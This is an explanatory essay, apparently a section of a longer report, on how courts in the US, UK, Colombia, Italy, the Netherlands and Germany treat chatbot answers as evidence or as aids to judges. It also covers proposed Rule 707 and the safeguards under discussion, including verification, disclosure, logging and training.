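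Cross-examination is the hardest requirement to replace. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. On that view, the printout avoids a hearsay objection because its source cannot be cross-examined, which is also its main weakness. The neighbour's lawyer could ask the owner what the prompt was, but the owner could not explain the 30-year figure. Questioning the chatbot further is a poor substitute, since models sometimes abandon an answer merely because a user pushes back.

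### Answers without sources

In *Oakley v Information Commissioner*, a freedom-of-information case decided on 18 April 2024, the appellant relied on AI searches, and a British tribunal compared the chatbot with an expert witness. According to the law firm Ashurst, the tribunal reasoned that an expert would have to explain "their expertise, the sources that they rely upon and the methodology". Nobody had explained the AI tool's sources or method, so the tribunal gave the evidence "little weight". Another tribunal later cited *Oakley* when it rejected an argument about how the Cabinet Office could have used AI to search its records.

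The tribunal gave the chatbot's answer some weight, though only a little, and the law firm Burges Salmon reads the decision as implying that AI could provide useful evidence in the right circumstances. A chatbot that links to its sources meets part of the tribunal's test, but if those sources support the answer, the party could file them instead.

In *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education*, decided on 22 February 2024, a federal judge considered how much the city should pay the Cuddy Law Firm, which represented a parent who had won a dispute over his son's right to a suitable public education. The firm defended its hourly rates with three surveys and a table of lawyers' fees, and cited ChatGPT-4 as a "cross-check". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Court Rejects Use of ChatGPT-4 as a 'Cross-Check'*, the judge called the use of ChatGPT-4 "utterly and unusually unpersuasive".

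The judge gave several reasons. Other courts had recently reprimanded lawyers who relied on ChatGPT and cited cases that did not exist. The firm had not identified what ChatGPT's conclusion was based on or whether any of that material was imaginary. The firm also had not shown that ChatGPT's conclusion took into account a series of local decisions rejecting the rates the firm wanted as excessive.

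The first reason is the weakest, because inventing a case citation and estimating a lawyer's hourly rate are different tasks. The last is much stronger, because a reasonable fee is partly a legal question, and an accurate account of what lawyers charge would not have settled it. The judge advised the firm to leave ChatGPT out of future fee applications unless it became dramatically more reliable, but even then the chatbot would need to take those local decisions into account.

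A cross-check is also useful only if it is reasonably independent of what it checks, and the firm could not rule out that ChatGPT had learned about lawyers' fees from the same surveys.

### Experts who check their work with AI

*Matter of Weber*, decided on 10 October 2024 by the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, concerned the management of a trust. An expert for the party challenging it had used Copilot to check a damages calculation. The agenda book reprints an account by the lawyers Barrington Dyer, Jacob Karim and Curtis Park, who explain that the expert could not remember the prompt and did not know what sources Copilot had used or how it worked.

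The court itself entered the same prompt into Copilot several times and got a different value each time. This was a useful test because at most one of the values could be exactly right. Differences of only a few dollars would have mattered less. Newer chatbots can often run a short program to do the arithmetic, which makes that part repeatable, but the program still needs the right inputs.

The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Copilot answered that experts should always verify them first. This was sensible advice but weak evidence of unreliability, because the answer came from the same system whose reliability was in question. If Copilot had answered that its calculations were perfectly reliable, the court would surely not have accepted that as proof.

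The court found no evidence in the record that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this calculation, and did not trust the expert's figures. The expert's presence did not make up for this, because he could answer questions about his own work but not about Copilot's calculations.

An expert who can explain a tool may still use it badly. Dyer and colleagues also describe *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), in which a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert's evidence about eight patents. He had used two commercial tools to assess their importance, but could not explain how the first calculated its scores. He understood the second, but had given its input factors equal weight without a reason. One factor was the number of inventors named on a patent, which the court doubted had much to do with the patent's value.

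### A ChatGPT conversation in Ferrara

An Italian judge went further than these courts and refused to treat a ChatGPT conversation as evidence at all. The Tribunale di Ferrara (2026) decided the case on 20 February and published the decision on 4 March. The case arose from a fatal crash in January 2021, when a van driver hit a stationary lorry in thick fog on the A13 motorway. The driver's brother blamed the motorway operator for inadequate warning signs and asked the court to appoint an expert before any lawsuit, a procedure meant to encourage settlement. He attached a ChatGPT conversation without explaining what it was supposed to prove.

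Judge Marianna Cocca rejected the application for other reasons. Whether the signs had been there was not a purely technical question, and a court-appointed expert in an earlier case had already found the driver solely responsible. Cocca then turned to the conversation, which was incomplete and possibly misleading because it did not include the prompt. It also cited two judgments that had little to do with the case, one of which concerned objections to debt enforcement. The brother's side gave no explanation when Cocca asked for one.

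Cocca concluded that the court should treat the conversation as if it did not exist. It was not a "document" in the procedural sense, or even atypical evidence, the Italian term for evidence that judges may consider although the code does not list its kind. Some of Cocca's reasons concern mistakes that another party could avoid by including the prompt and checking the references. But Cocca also wrote that chatbots' answers cannot serve as proof unless AI becomes more advanced in the legal field. No filing could overcome that objection, and the judge could have decided the case without it.

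A conversation with a chatbot can be a document in some cases. If someone sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely accused them of a crime, the conversation would be the obvious evidence of what ChatGPT had written. The difficulty arises when a party uses a conversation to prove that what ChatGPT wrote is true.

Giancone (2026), in *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non costituiscono prove in giudizio*, notes that Italian scholars have proposed several categories for AI-generated writing, including electronic documents, atypical evidence and mere clues that need support from other evidence. Giancone also quotes a ruling of 19 March 2026 by the Turin Court of Appeal, which held that the reliability of answers from AI systems "cannot be presumed". A party needs concrete proof of how much the system knows, how well it avoids errors and whether its answers are valid.

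Giancone thinks the Turin ruling confirms the Ferrara approach, but the Turin ruling seems more open to AI evidence, because a party could at least try to provide the proof that the court wanted. The Turin approach is better because it lets courts respond to better models and testing without first deciding whether AI in general has become good enough.

### Proposed Rule 707

American rule-makers' first draft of a new Rule 707, which Law360 quoted, applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. If Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness, the machine's output would have to meet that rule's four requirements. Without such a rule, a party could avoid Rule 702's reliability test by offering machine output instead of expert testimony.

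The draft made an exception for "basic scientific instruments", which the drafters later changed to "simple" ones. The drafters did not want courts to hold hearings about thermometers. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, warned the committee in November 2025 that companies might describe complex software as "simple math" to qualify for the exception. She suggested dropping the exception and relying on Rule 201, under which courts could take judicial notice of indisputable instruments.

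Roth's alternative was to exempt machines that were accessible to the general public and whose reliability was well known to it. One committee member objected that a program could be well known and well regarded but still unreliable. This is a good objection, because the public is very familiar with ChatGPT, but people can be familiar with a chatbot without knowing how often it is wrong about solar panels.

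By May 2026 the committee had a longer draft, which made these changes:

- It covered "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence.
- It ordinarily required an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the evidence, but allowed other proof in exceptional circumstances.
- It required a party to give the other side reasonable notice before offering the evidence.
- It replaced the exception for simple instruments with one for facts that qualify for judicial notice.

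The draft's explanatory note suggests that the judge ask whether researchers have validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But an expert might overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting studies that show a low error rate.

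The owner's 30-year figure would be unlikely to meet this draft's requirements. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly use questions with one right answer, so they do not validate a chatbot's estimates of how long things last. The owner would also need an expert on language models, who might well charge more than a solar panel engineer. This fits the drafters' aim of not encouraging parties to offer AI output instead of live experts.

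Rule 707 would not cover a chatbot answer that a witness could give from ordinary experience, without expertise, because Rule 702 would not apply to that witness. The answer that dogs suffer in hot cars might be one example, though jurors would already know this.

### A rule that may never take effect

The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. In its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

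Opponents of proposed Rule 707 objected for different reasons. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Bar Association also considered it redundant (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's aim but thought its wording would let in more unreliable testimony (WLF, *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026).

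*Gafford* counts against the claim that Rule 707 would be redundant. The court did not apply Rule 702 to the AirTag's output and accepted a lay witness's test under the authentication rule, which is much easier to satisfy. The result may have been sensible because an AirTag is far simpler than a language model, but the same reasoning could let in output from less reliable software. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the committee, cited the case as an example of what could happen without Rule 707.

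On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment until it had heard from technology experts. It scheduled a symposium for October, and Lawyers for Civil Justice, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, urged it to discuss whether a party could properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Federal courts therefore still have to use the existing rules.

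### Judicial notice as a way round the rule

The new draft's exception for judicial notice could matter a great deal if the rule is ever revived. Its text exempts "facts that may be judicially noticed under Rule 201", but the explanatory note describes a different exemption, which applies "if the reliability of an AI process is subject to judicial notice".

The text causes no problem if the court can establish the fact without AI. If a party offers a chatbot's answer about the time of sunrise, the judge can take notice of the time from an almanac and ignore the chatbot. The note's version concerns the reliability of the system itself. A court might treat a mapping program as indisputably reliable for placing coordinates, as the Ninth Circuit did with Google Earth, and then accept its output without a Rule 707 hearing.

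Neither version should help a party with an unsupported chatbot answer. Rule 707 would require the judge to find that the system was probably reliable. Rule 201 is stricter because it requires a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute, so an answer that failed under Rule 707 would be very unlikely to qualify under Rule 201.

A judge might apply Rule 201 too loosely. For example, a party could attach a chatbot's answer to a request for judicial notice and describe the chatbot as an accurate source that anyone can check. If the judge agreed, the party would need no expert, and a civil jury would have to accept the answer as fact even if it were too unreliable to be admitted as evidence. The drafters could prevent this by stating that a court may not use an AI system's answer to establish that the same answer is indisputable.

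In November 2025, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked whether courts could take judicial notice of the output of DNA software that judges had admitted in hundreds of cases. Roth thought they could not. A long record of admission shows that many judges considered the software good enough for a jury to hear, which is a lower standard than being beyond reasonable dispute. The argument for judicial notice would be even weaker for a chatbot, because rulings about one version might not apply to the next.

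Rule 707 would also not apply when a judge consults a chatbot on their own, because it covers evidence that a party offers. Only Rule 201 and the ban on independent investigation would apply, so a chatbot's answer could face a stricter procedure when a party offered it than when a judge asked for it.

### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

Some lawyers have filed chatbot output without checking it or telling the court where it came from. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that courts have sanctioned dozens of lawyers over briefs in which AI invented cases or misquoted the law. The case Scarcella describes, *State v. Sandoval*, is more serious because ChatGPT invented testimony.

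Stephen Aarons represented Oscar Renee Sandoval in his appeal against a murder conviction and life sentence. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The resulting brief contained made-up police testimony and witnesses who did not exist. It apparently included invented statements that the gunman had worn dark trousers and a white shirt. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. Sandoval has a new lawyer, and the appeal is pending.

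Aarons had the trial materials and could have compared the summary with them. The incident shows that a chatbot's summary can be wrong even when the chatbot has been given the right documents. It also shows why a lawyer should check each quotation against the transcript instead of asking the chatbot whether its summary is correct.

Such cases are poor evidence of how often chatbots answer ordinary factual questions wrongly. A model has more chances to make mistakes when condensing a long trial record than when answering a question about the boiling point of water. News reports also cover the failures without counting the briefs that caused no trouble. A hundred sanctioned lawyers would amount to one for every 100 AI-assisted briefs if lawyers had filed 10,000 of them, but one for every 10,000 if they had filed a million. Neither rate would include mistakes that nobody caught.

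Invented witnesses, like invented cases, are also easier to catch than a wrong estimate, because anyone with the trial record can check it for their names.

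## Other judges who consulted chatbots, and how reviewing courts responded

Judges as well as lawyers have put unchecked chatbot output into court documents. Some judges have signed rulings that cited invented cases, and others have openly quoted a chatbot's answers. Few of them asked the chatbot for a fact, so most of their rulings do not raise the question of judicial notice. But reviewing courts have had to consider how far a judge may rely on a chatbot, and their reasoning also matters for judges who ask about facts.

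### Facts, law, summaries and drafts

The recorded uses differ in what the judge took from the chatbot, and so in what a reviewing court can check it against:

| What the judge took | Examples | What a reviewing court can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The lifespan of solar panels; the danger to a dog in a hot car | An outside source, if there is one |
| A statement of law | Rulings in Colombia and Pakistan | Statutes and earlier judgments |
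| A summary | An English appeal judge's paragraph on an area of law | The material it summarises |
| A draft | Two American federal rulings withdrawn in 2025 | The case file and the law |

Judicial notice excuses the parties from proving a fact. They do not normally have to prove their own country's law either, because courts are supposed to know it. If a judge gets the law wrong by relying on a chatbot, an appeal court can correct the mistake by reading the statute. A chatbot's summary or draft adds no new fact if it stays within the case file.

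However, a draft can include facts from outside the case file. Suppose a tool with web search writes the background section of a judgment and adds that solar panels last 25 years. If the judge signs the judgment and the figure affects the result, the judge has relied on an unproved fact without asking the tool for one.

In 2023, according to Capasso, an Indian judge asked a chatbot for advice on whether to grant bail to a murder suspect, and a Pakistani judge asked one for a legal definition of consent in a sexual violence case. The Pakistani judge's question resembles Judge Newsom's about "landscaping", but a legal definition depends on statutes and precedents that the judge could have read. The Indian judge's question is more troubling because bail was the very issue the judge had to decide.

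In September 2023, Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law, found the answer acceptable and put it in a judgment. This use was safer because he was already an expert in that area and could recognise a mistake. A judge who asks how long solar panels last usually does not know, and so cannot check the chatbot's answer in the same way.

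### Four questions about an autistic child

The Colombian case shows in unusual detail how a higher court examined a judge's use of ChatGPT. In August 2022, a mother in Cartagena asked her young son's health insurer to exempt him from fees for his autism therapy and to pay for his transport. The insurer did not grant the exemption, so she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. The insurer argued that autism was not in itself a mental disability that qualified for the exemption. The mother won in December, and the insurer appealed.

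The appeal judge, whom La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico con la ayuda de robot* names as Juan Manuel Padilla, upheld the decision on 30 January 2023. He reasoned that the insurer had not shown that the mother could afford the fees, which therefore stood between the boy and his treatment. He then announced that he would use ChatGPT 3.5 to extend his arguments, and printed four questions with the answers. Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the judgment of Colombia's Constitutional Court on the case, reproduces them in full. In short, they were:

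| Question | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Is an autistic child exempt from fees for therapy? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 |
| Should courts grant *tutelas* in these cases? | Probably, if the fees harm the child's right to health, but every case is different |
| Is charging the fee a barrier to health care? | Yes, in some cases, especially for families with little money |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes (it named no case) |

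The first and last questions are about law, and the second is about how to decide the case. Only the third is partly about facts. Its answer, that fees are a barrier in some cases, could not show that they were a barrier for this family. The judge already had a basis for finding that they were, because the mother had stated that she could not pay and the insurer had not refuted it.

Padilla wrote that he used the chatbot to save drafting time and that he had checked the information. He later compared the chatbot to a library catalogue, and also described its answers as legal doctrine without any scholars behind it. The second description is more accurate, because a catalogue leads to a document with an author, while the only thing a reader could look up from these answers was a statute, Law 1753 of 2015. That was the wrong statute. It is a national development plan, and the exemption, though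 real, came from other laws and regulations.

### The Constitutional Court asks again

The Corte Constitucional at first declined to review the case, but took it after two of its own judges and the national ombudsman pressed it to. It questioned Padilla under oath and sought the views of universities, civil society groups and OpenAI. On 8 March 2024, three members of its staff also put Padilla's questions to ChatGPT 3.5 from separate accounts and devices. Their answers to the first question were less definite than the one he had received:

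| Who asked | Is the child exempt? |
|---|---|
| Padilla, January 2023 | Yes |
| Staff member using Padilla's exact words | It can vary from country to country |
| Staff member who claimed to be a Colombian labour judge | It may depend on the type of disability and the family's finances |
| Staff member who claimed to be a law student in Colombia | It may depend on the insurance scheme, medical advice and other factors |

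The court concluded that the answers changed over time and with the context the user supplied. Each person asked only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. But the two people who mentioned Colombia got answers about Colombian rules, while the one who used Padilla's exact words did not.

Padilla's first question did not mention Colombia, but ChatGPT's answer did. The question's wording may have led the earlier version of ChatGPT to answer about Colombia, or Padilla may have supplied context that the ruling leaves out. A complete transcript would have shown which happened. The court did not resolve this, although it criticised him for giving only a partial account of how he had used the tool.

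The court's own use of sources had flaws. It asked ChatGPT whether it could issue a judicial decision, and treated the answer "no" as evidence that the tool could identify its limits. That evidence is as weak as Copilot's advice about its own calculations in *Matter of Weber*. The court also took a number that readers can't check from an ordinary web source. It repeated a claim that about 62 percent of the information on the internet is unreliable, unverified or possibly false, but its footnote gives only the home page of Ireland's statistics office, without identifying the survey.

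### Assistance or reliance

On 2 August 2024, the court held that Padilla had used ChatGPT improperly but that his decision was still valid. It found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility, though he had protected the family's privacy by leaving personal data out of the prompts. It also found that the family's right to due process was intact because ChatGPT had not replaced Padilla, who had identified the law, considered the circumstances and reached a conclusion before using it.

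This test has a weakness, because the order of paragraphs in a judgment does not prove the order in which the judge thought. A judge could ask a chatbot for the answer, then write several pages of conventional reasons and quote the chatbot at the end. Padilla testified that he had decided first, and the structure of his ruling supported his account, but an appeal court will not always have testimony from the judge.

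Another test is to delete the chatbot's output and see whether the remaining reasons still support the result. If they do, the chatbot only assisted the judge; otherwise, the judge relied on it. Padilla's ruling passes because the insurer's failure to refute the mother's poverty supports the order without ChatGPT. The Dutch solar-panel judgment fails unless the court can get the panels' lifespan from somewhere else, because the calculation multiplies by that number of years.

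This test cannot show what influenced the judge either. A chatbot may have suggested a conclusion for which the judge then found good reasons. But those reasons are in the judgment, so the parties can challenge them and an appeal court can review them, whereas a number that only a chatbot supplied comes with no reasons to examine.

The court also warned against unnecessary arguments in judgments, which makes it hard to justify quoting a chatbot as Padilla did. A judge who uses the answer to support a necessary step is relying on it, and any other quotation makes the judgment less clear. Disclosure is still useful when the judge does not rely on the answer, but a short note and a transcript in the file would be enough.

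### What the twelve criteria mean for facts

The court set twelve criteria for judges who use AI. Four are especially relevant to a judge who wants a fact:

- **Transparency:** the judge must disclose what the tool contributed and where, so that the parties can contest it.
- **Responsibility:** the judge must understand the tool, be able to explain why it was needed, and verify what it supplied.
- **No substitution of human reasoning:** the judge must interpret the facts, weigh the evidence and decide.
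- **Seriousness and verification:** the judge must strictly examine the tool's sources, limits and risks.

The other eight are privacy, risk prevention, equality, human control, ethical regulation, good practice, continuous monitoring and suitability. The court made its ruling apply beyond the parties to the case and told the body that runs the judiciary to publish guidance.

It also distinguished descriptive questions from normative ones. A judge may ask a general chatbot what autism spectrum disorder is, or which sources to consult on autistic children's right to health, but must treat the answers as risky and verify them. Padilla's second question was clearly inadmissible by that standard, because a judge may not ask how to resolve a case.

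The ruling seems to let a judge ask a chatbot how long solar panels last, because that is a descriptive question. To use the answer, the judge would have to verify it and give the parties a real chance to contest it. The court thought the parties could not properly contest a result without knowing what data and processing produced it. An official record that a chatbot has found can meet these conditions, but a figure from ChatGPT 3.5 alone could not.

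The court told judges to avoid "black box" systems, whose inputs and outputs are known but whose processing is not. This is difficult to apply because, read strictly, it excludes ChatGPT, the tool for which the court was setting conditions. It makes more sense as a warning against using an output that the judge cannot verify in some other way.

The Italian scholars Barbareschi and Giubilei take a stricter view in *Il giudice chatbot* (2025). They accept chatbots as administrative support but reject any active role for them in producing a decision. They argue that a chatbot given the whole case may fail to pick out the facts that matter, and that if the judge picks them out first, it would be simpler to let the judge decide. Better models weaken the first objection, and the second is overstated, since a judge might select the facts well and still benefit from help with a calculation. But choosing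 what goes into a prompt is part of judging, as in *Ross*, where the question about the hot car left out the possible shade.

Italian law now draws a similar line. Under article 15 of a 2025 statute, quoted in Longo's *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia* (2026), only the judge may decide how to assess facts and evidence. The article leaves open whether a judge may ask a chatbot for a figure and then assess it personally. The deletion test is more useful for that question because it depends on what supports the figure rather than who formally adopted it.

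### Drafts that nobody checked

Padilla knew what ChatGPT had written, but two American federal judges blamed people who worked for them when they withdrew rulings in 2025 that contained AI-generated errors. According to heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*, Judge Wingate said a legal assistant had used the AI search tool Perplexity for a preliminary draft. Judge Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, against the rules of both the court and the intern's university.

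Both judges added that drafts normally go through several stages of review, including a software check of case references, but that these two drafts had not. Neither explained why. A judge issued each decision, so a human was nominally in control. Longo worries that human supervision may gradually become a formality as the technology improves, and these rulings show that it can fail even while the tools still make obvious mistakes.

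A fake case can also reach a judge through one of the parties. American courts often ask the winning side to draft the order, which the judge then signs. Willison (2025), in *3rd July 2025*, quotes a legal journalist's account of a trial judge who issued an order based on fake cases before an appeal court stopped it.

In *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided on 10 June 2026, Georgia's Court of Appeals reviewed a trial court order that cited an invented case. The order had been drafted by the lawyer for the plaintiffs, Black former school principals who had sued for race discrimination. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports that the appeals court called the practice of signing such orders with hallucinated authorities "regrettable". The court overturned the order and held that the school district was immune from some of the plaintiffs' claims, according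 to *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026). Immunity therefore mattered in the appeal as well as the invented case.

These decisions only partly show how an appeal court would treat a fact that a judge took from a chatbot. An appeal court that spots an invented case can decide the legal question itself. But if a trial judge took a wrong lifespan from a chatbot, the appeal court might have no evidence to work out the right one. The Dutch Supreme Court's rulings on judges' internet searches offer a better model. It overturned decisions that relied on such searches because the parties had no chance to comment, without first having to show that the information was wrong.

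Litigants can also lose an objection by not raising it in time. Berman refers to a ruling, which he covered in March 2026, that a litigant had forfeited the argument that a court was wrong to rely on fictional cases. A similar rule would be harsh on someone who could not have known that a figure came from a chatbot.

### The uses nobody hears about

All these examples became public because a judge disclosed using a chatbot or somebody noticed a mistake. The Corte Constitucional recognised that there may be many more. Longo writes that judges, prosecutors, court staff and lawyers now use chatbots for legal documents and decisions, often without authorisation. Barbareschi and Giubilei write that a growing number of judges base decisions on chatbot answers "more or less openly".

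The known cases are also unrepresentative. Judges who disclose using a chatbot presumably think they can defend what they did, and the mistakes that others discover are mostly easy to find. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 judgments cite a case invented by a chatbot and another 50 use a wrong figure from one. If readers notice 40 of the invented cases but only two of the wrong figures, invented cases will make up about 95 percent of the known errors but only half of all errors.

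Even a more thorough count of known errors would not show how often judges use chatbots, or how often they get a right answer. According to Willison, a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations listed 116 on 25 May 2025 and 168 by early July. Longo, writing a year later, puts the total at just under a thousand. The growth may reflect more mistakes, more people looking for them, or both.

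Disclosing the use of a chatbot also exposes a judge to criticism. Because Padilla printed his questions and ChatGPT's answers, the Constitutional Court could find the wrong statute in those answers and criticise him for it. If he had copied the same statute into his own reasoning without mentioning ChatGPT, the court might have corrected it as an ordinary legal mistake without knowing its source.

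## Safeguards that courts and rule-makers have proposed

Courts can't depend on judges to volunteer what they asked a chatbot, so court leaders, legislators and scholars have proposed safeguards. Most are meant for summaries and draft judgments, and some work less well when a judge wants a single fact, such as how long a solar panel lasts.

### Bans on asking chatbots for facts

Some proposals ban chatbots outright. The Dutch Council for the Judiciary, for example, has banned commercial ones. A ban addresses two problems, since nobody can trace an unsupported answer to a source, and a judge who asks for one is usually looking for facts outside the case. The Dutch judiciary's 2025 AI strategy, as van Duin and Rietveld describe it, lists opportunities such as summarising judgments, finding case law and analysing large files, none of which involves looking up facts about the outside world.

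In guidance issued in December 2023 and since updated, the judiciary of England and Wales discouraged such use, describing AI tools as a poor way to research new information that a judge can't check. It also accepted that generative AI could be a useful secondary tool.

In Germany, the presidents of the higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) would let AI search, sort and structure material, but they want people to weigh the evidence, apply the law and exercise discretion. They are also wary of systems that independently help to establish disputed facts. A chatbot that supplies a disputed lifespan is one such system.

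Under Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025, which Longo quotes, only the judge may interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, and decide what order to issue. This stops a court from letting software decide a case, but the Dutch judge in the solar-panel case could have replied that a person had chosen the figure of 27.5 years.

A German ban on judges' use of AI may conflict with the constitution's guarantee of judicial independence. That guarantee protects the preparation of a decision as well as the decision itself, and the country's court presidents write that any rule requiring or forbidding AI in this work must respect it. A justice ministry might therefore have trouble forbidding a judge to ask a chatbot about solar panels. A ban would be more likely to survive a challenge if parliament wrote it into the rules of procedure, because independent judges must still obey statutes.

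A complete ban is also hard to enforce because ordinary search engines display AI-written answers, and it would deprive judges of a useful check on their own assumptions. A narrower rule that no finding of fact may rest on a chatbot's answer would still allow that check.

### Checking the answer in another source

Verification is meant to catch hallucinations. The Colombian Constitutional Court includes it among its twelve criteria, and van Duin and Rietveld would have judges check every output against other reliable sources. The German presidents want court software to link its output to its source passages so that judges can check them quickly.

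Checking a model's answer is harder than it sounds. According to the German court presidents, people who trust automated advice too much either follow it despite having information that contradicts it or miss its errors because they have stopped looking. Even for sceptics, an answer on the screen becomes an anchor, because departing from it feels like extra work. A judge who has read "25 to 30 years" and then finds a page that gives 22 may look for reasons to discount the page.

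A judge could resist this by writing down a plausible range before asking the chatbot, or a clerk could look up the figure without seeing the chatbot's answer. The presidents suggest building similar obstacles into software that drafts decisions, for example by making the judge sketch the reasoning first.

Verification becomes more tedious as models improve, because judges must do more checks to find each error. If each check takes ten minutes and the chatbot is wrong once in 50 questions, a judge spends a little over eight hours checking for every error found. If the chatbot is wrong once in 200 questions, the judge spends about 33 hours. It takes discipline to keep checking when errors are that rare, and a court that measures its judges by the number of cases they finish will not encourage it.

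The second source must also be independent of the first. An installer's web page cannot confirm a chatbot's answer if the installer used a chatbot to write the page, and three pages that repeat the same manufacturer's figure count as one source.

### Telling the parties, and telling them in time

Disclosure addresses a different problem, that the parties may not know the judge used a chatbot. Transparency is a core principle of the Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in courts. Van Duin and Rietveld want judges to state when and how they used generative AI and how they verified the output. Such a statement can be short. In a footnote to their own article, they name ChatGPT-4o, say they used it only for suggestions on wording and sentence structure, and accept responsibility for the content. The solar-panel judgment gave the neighbours less information than this about a number that determined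 the size of the award.

The German court presidents are less definite. They think courts must always consider when and how far to tell the parties about the use of AI, particularly where AI has assessed the parties' chances of winning and the judge has not fully worked through the assessment.

European legislation does little to fill this gap. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to label some AI-generated texts, but exempts texts that a person has reviewed and taken responsibility for. The German presidents conclude that courts' publications fall within the exemption. Italy's Law 132/2025 requires lawyers to tell their clients which AI systems they use, but its article 15 places no similar duty on judges.

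A statement in the judgment also comes too late for anyone to respond to it. Courts need a rule that judges must show the parties any factual material from a chatbot before deciding, as Dutch courts already require for a judge's internet searches. A general duty to disclose every use could make the important uses hard to find among notices about trivial ones, such as correcting punctuation. It would be better to require disclosure only when the chatbot supplied or changed something that a party might dispute. Even then, the parties may have nothing to check if the chatbot gave no source.

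### Approved tools and confidential information

Judge Howard's concurrence in *Ross v. United States* (District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 2025) is mainly about what judges may disclose when they use a chatbot. The court doesn't announce which judges will hear a case until the week before oral argument. If a judge uploads the briefs before then to a chatbot whose developer trains on users' material, the judge's username or internet address could reveal who is on the panel. Confidential reasoning could also leak before the decision, and unredacted files could expose children's names or bank account numbers.

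Howard saw no such danger in the other two judges' use of ChatGPT in *Ross*. Deahl had asked general questions, and the majority had asked about a car from an earlier case. But confidentiality can conflict with accuracy. Deahl's question about the hot car was safe partly because it left out details such as possible shade, which also made the answer less useful. A judge who asks about solar panels can more easily avoid this conflict, because the year of installation and the type of panel can improve the answer without identifying anyone.

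Howard also warned that bias can enter an AI system at several stages, and that a judge who relies on a biased system may breach the ethical duty to be impartial. Not understanding the technology is a weak defence, because judges also have a duty to be competent. On the question of how long a solar panel lasts, the most likely bias is commercial, because the companies that sell panels have reason to publish optimistic figures.

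Howard hoped that new products for governments would offer enough security and privacy for courts. The German court presidents want more control and would, where possible, exclude systems whose developers keep their training data secret, which would rule out many commercial chatbots. They also fear that general-purpose tools from outside companies could leak data or influence courts unnoticed. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are developing a language model for the courts. In Italy, the Ministry of Justice is responsible for the testing and use of AI in courts until the AI Act is implemented.

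A secure tool can still give wrong answers. Van Duin and Rietveld cite research in which specialised legal tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases. Newer models perform better, but a court might well have approved tools like these. A model developed from court files may also contain a lot of information about lawsuits over solar panels but little about the panels themselves. If the approved tool can't search the web, which is true of the Dutch judiciary's assistant, a judge who needs a fact has a reason to try an unapproved tool on a phone.

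### Asking more than once

Judge Newsom recommended repeating queries and comparing models when using them to interpret words. These checks are meant to expose unstable answers. A court could sensibly require the judge to consult another source whenever the answers disagree. Agreement should not be enough to establish a fact, because models share many of their errors. The judge should disclose every run, whether or not the answers agree.

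The German court presidents also suggest that software should act as devil's advocate and argue against its own proposed decision. A judge could likewise ask a chatbot why its figure might be wrong. The chatbot will probably produce objections even if the figure is right, and some models abandon correct answers when challenged. So the judge should ignore whether the chatbot changes its answer and look for an objection that someone can check, for example that the average includes panels their owners removed early.

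### Records that outlast the appeal

An appeal court needs to know what the judge asked and what the model returned. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the system and does not record a judge's questions.

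The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many appeals. Staff of Colombia's Constitutional Court repeated Judge Padilla's four questions more than thirteen months after his ruling. If the only record of the original answers had been a log kept for six months, the staff could not have compared the new answers with them. A transcript kept in the case file for as long as the file itself would be more useful.

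Filing a full transcript could expose the kind of deliberation that Howard wanted to protect, because a judge may have mixed factual questions with thoughts about who should win. The easiest solution is for the judge to ask each factual question in a separate conversation, which also stops earlier remarks from influencing the answer.

A transcript lets an appeal court see whether the question was fair and whether the judge copied the answer correctly, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

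### Training

Training is the safeguard with the fewest opponents. It is the first of van Duin and Rietveld's three conditions for responsible use, UNESCO promotes it in a toolkit for judges, and the German presidents want to make it compulsory. Italian law makes the Ministry of Justice responsible for training judges and court staff. Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, obliges organisations that use AI to make sure their staff understand it. The European Commission later proposed replacing this obligation with a duty on itself and the member states to promote such knowledge.

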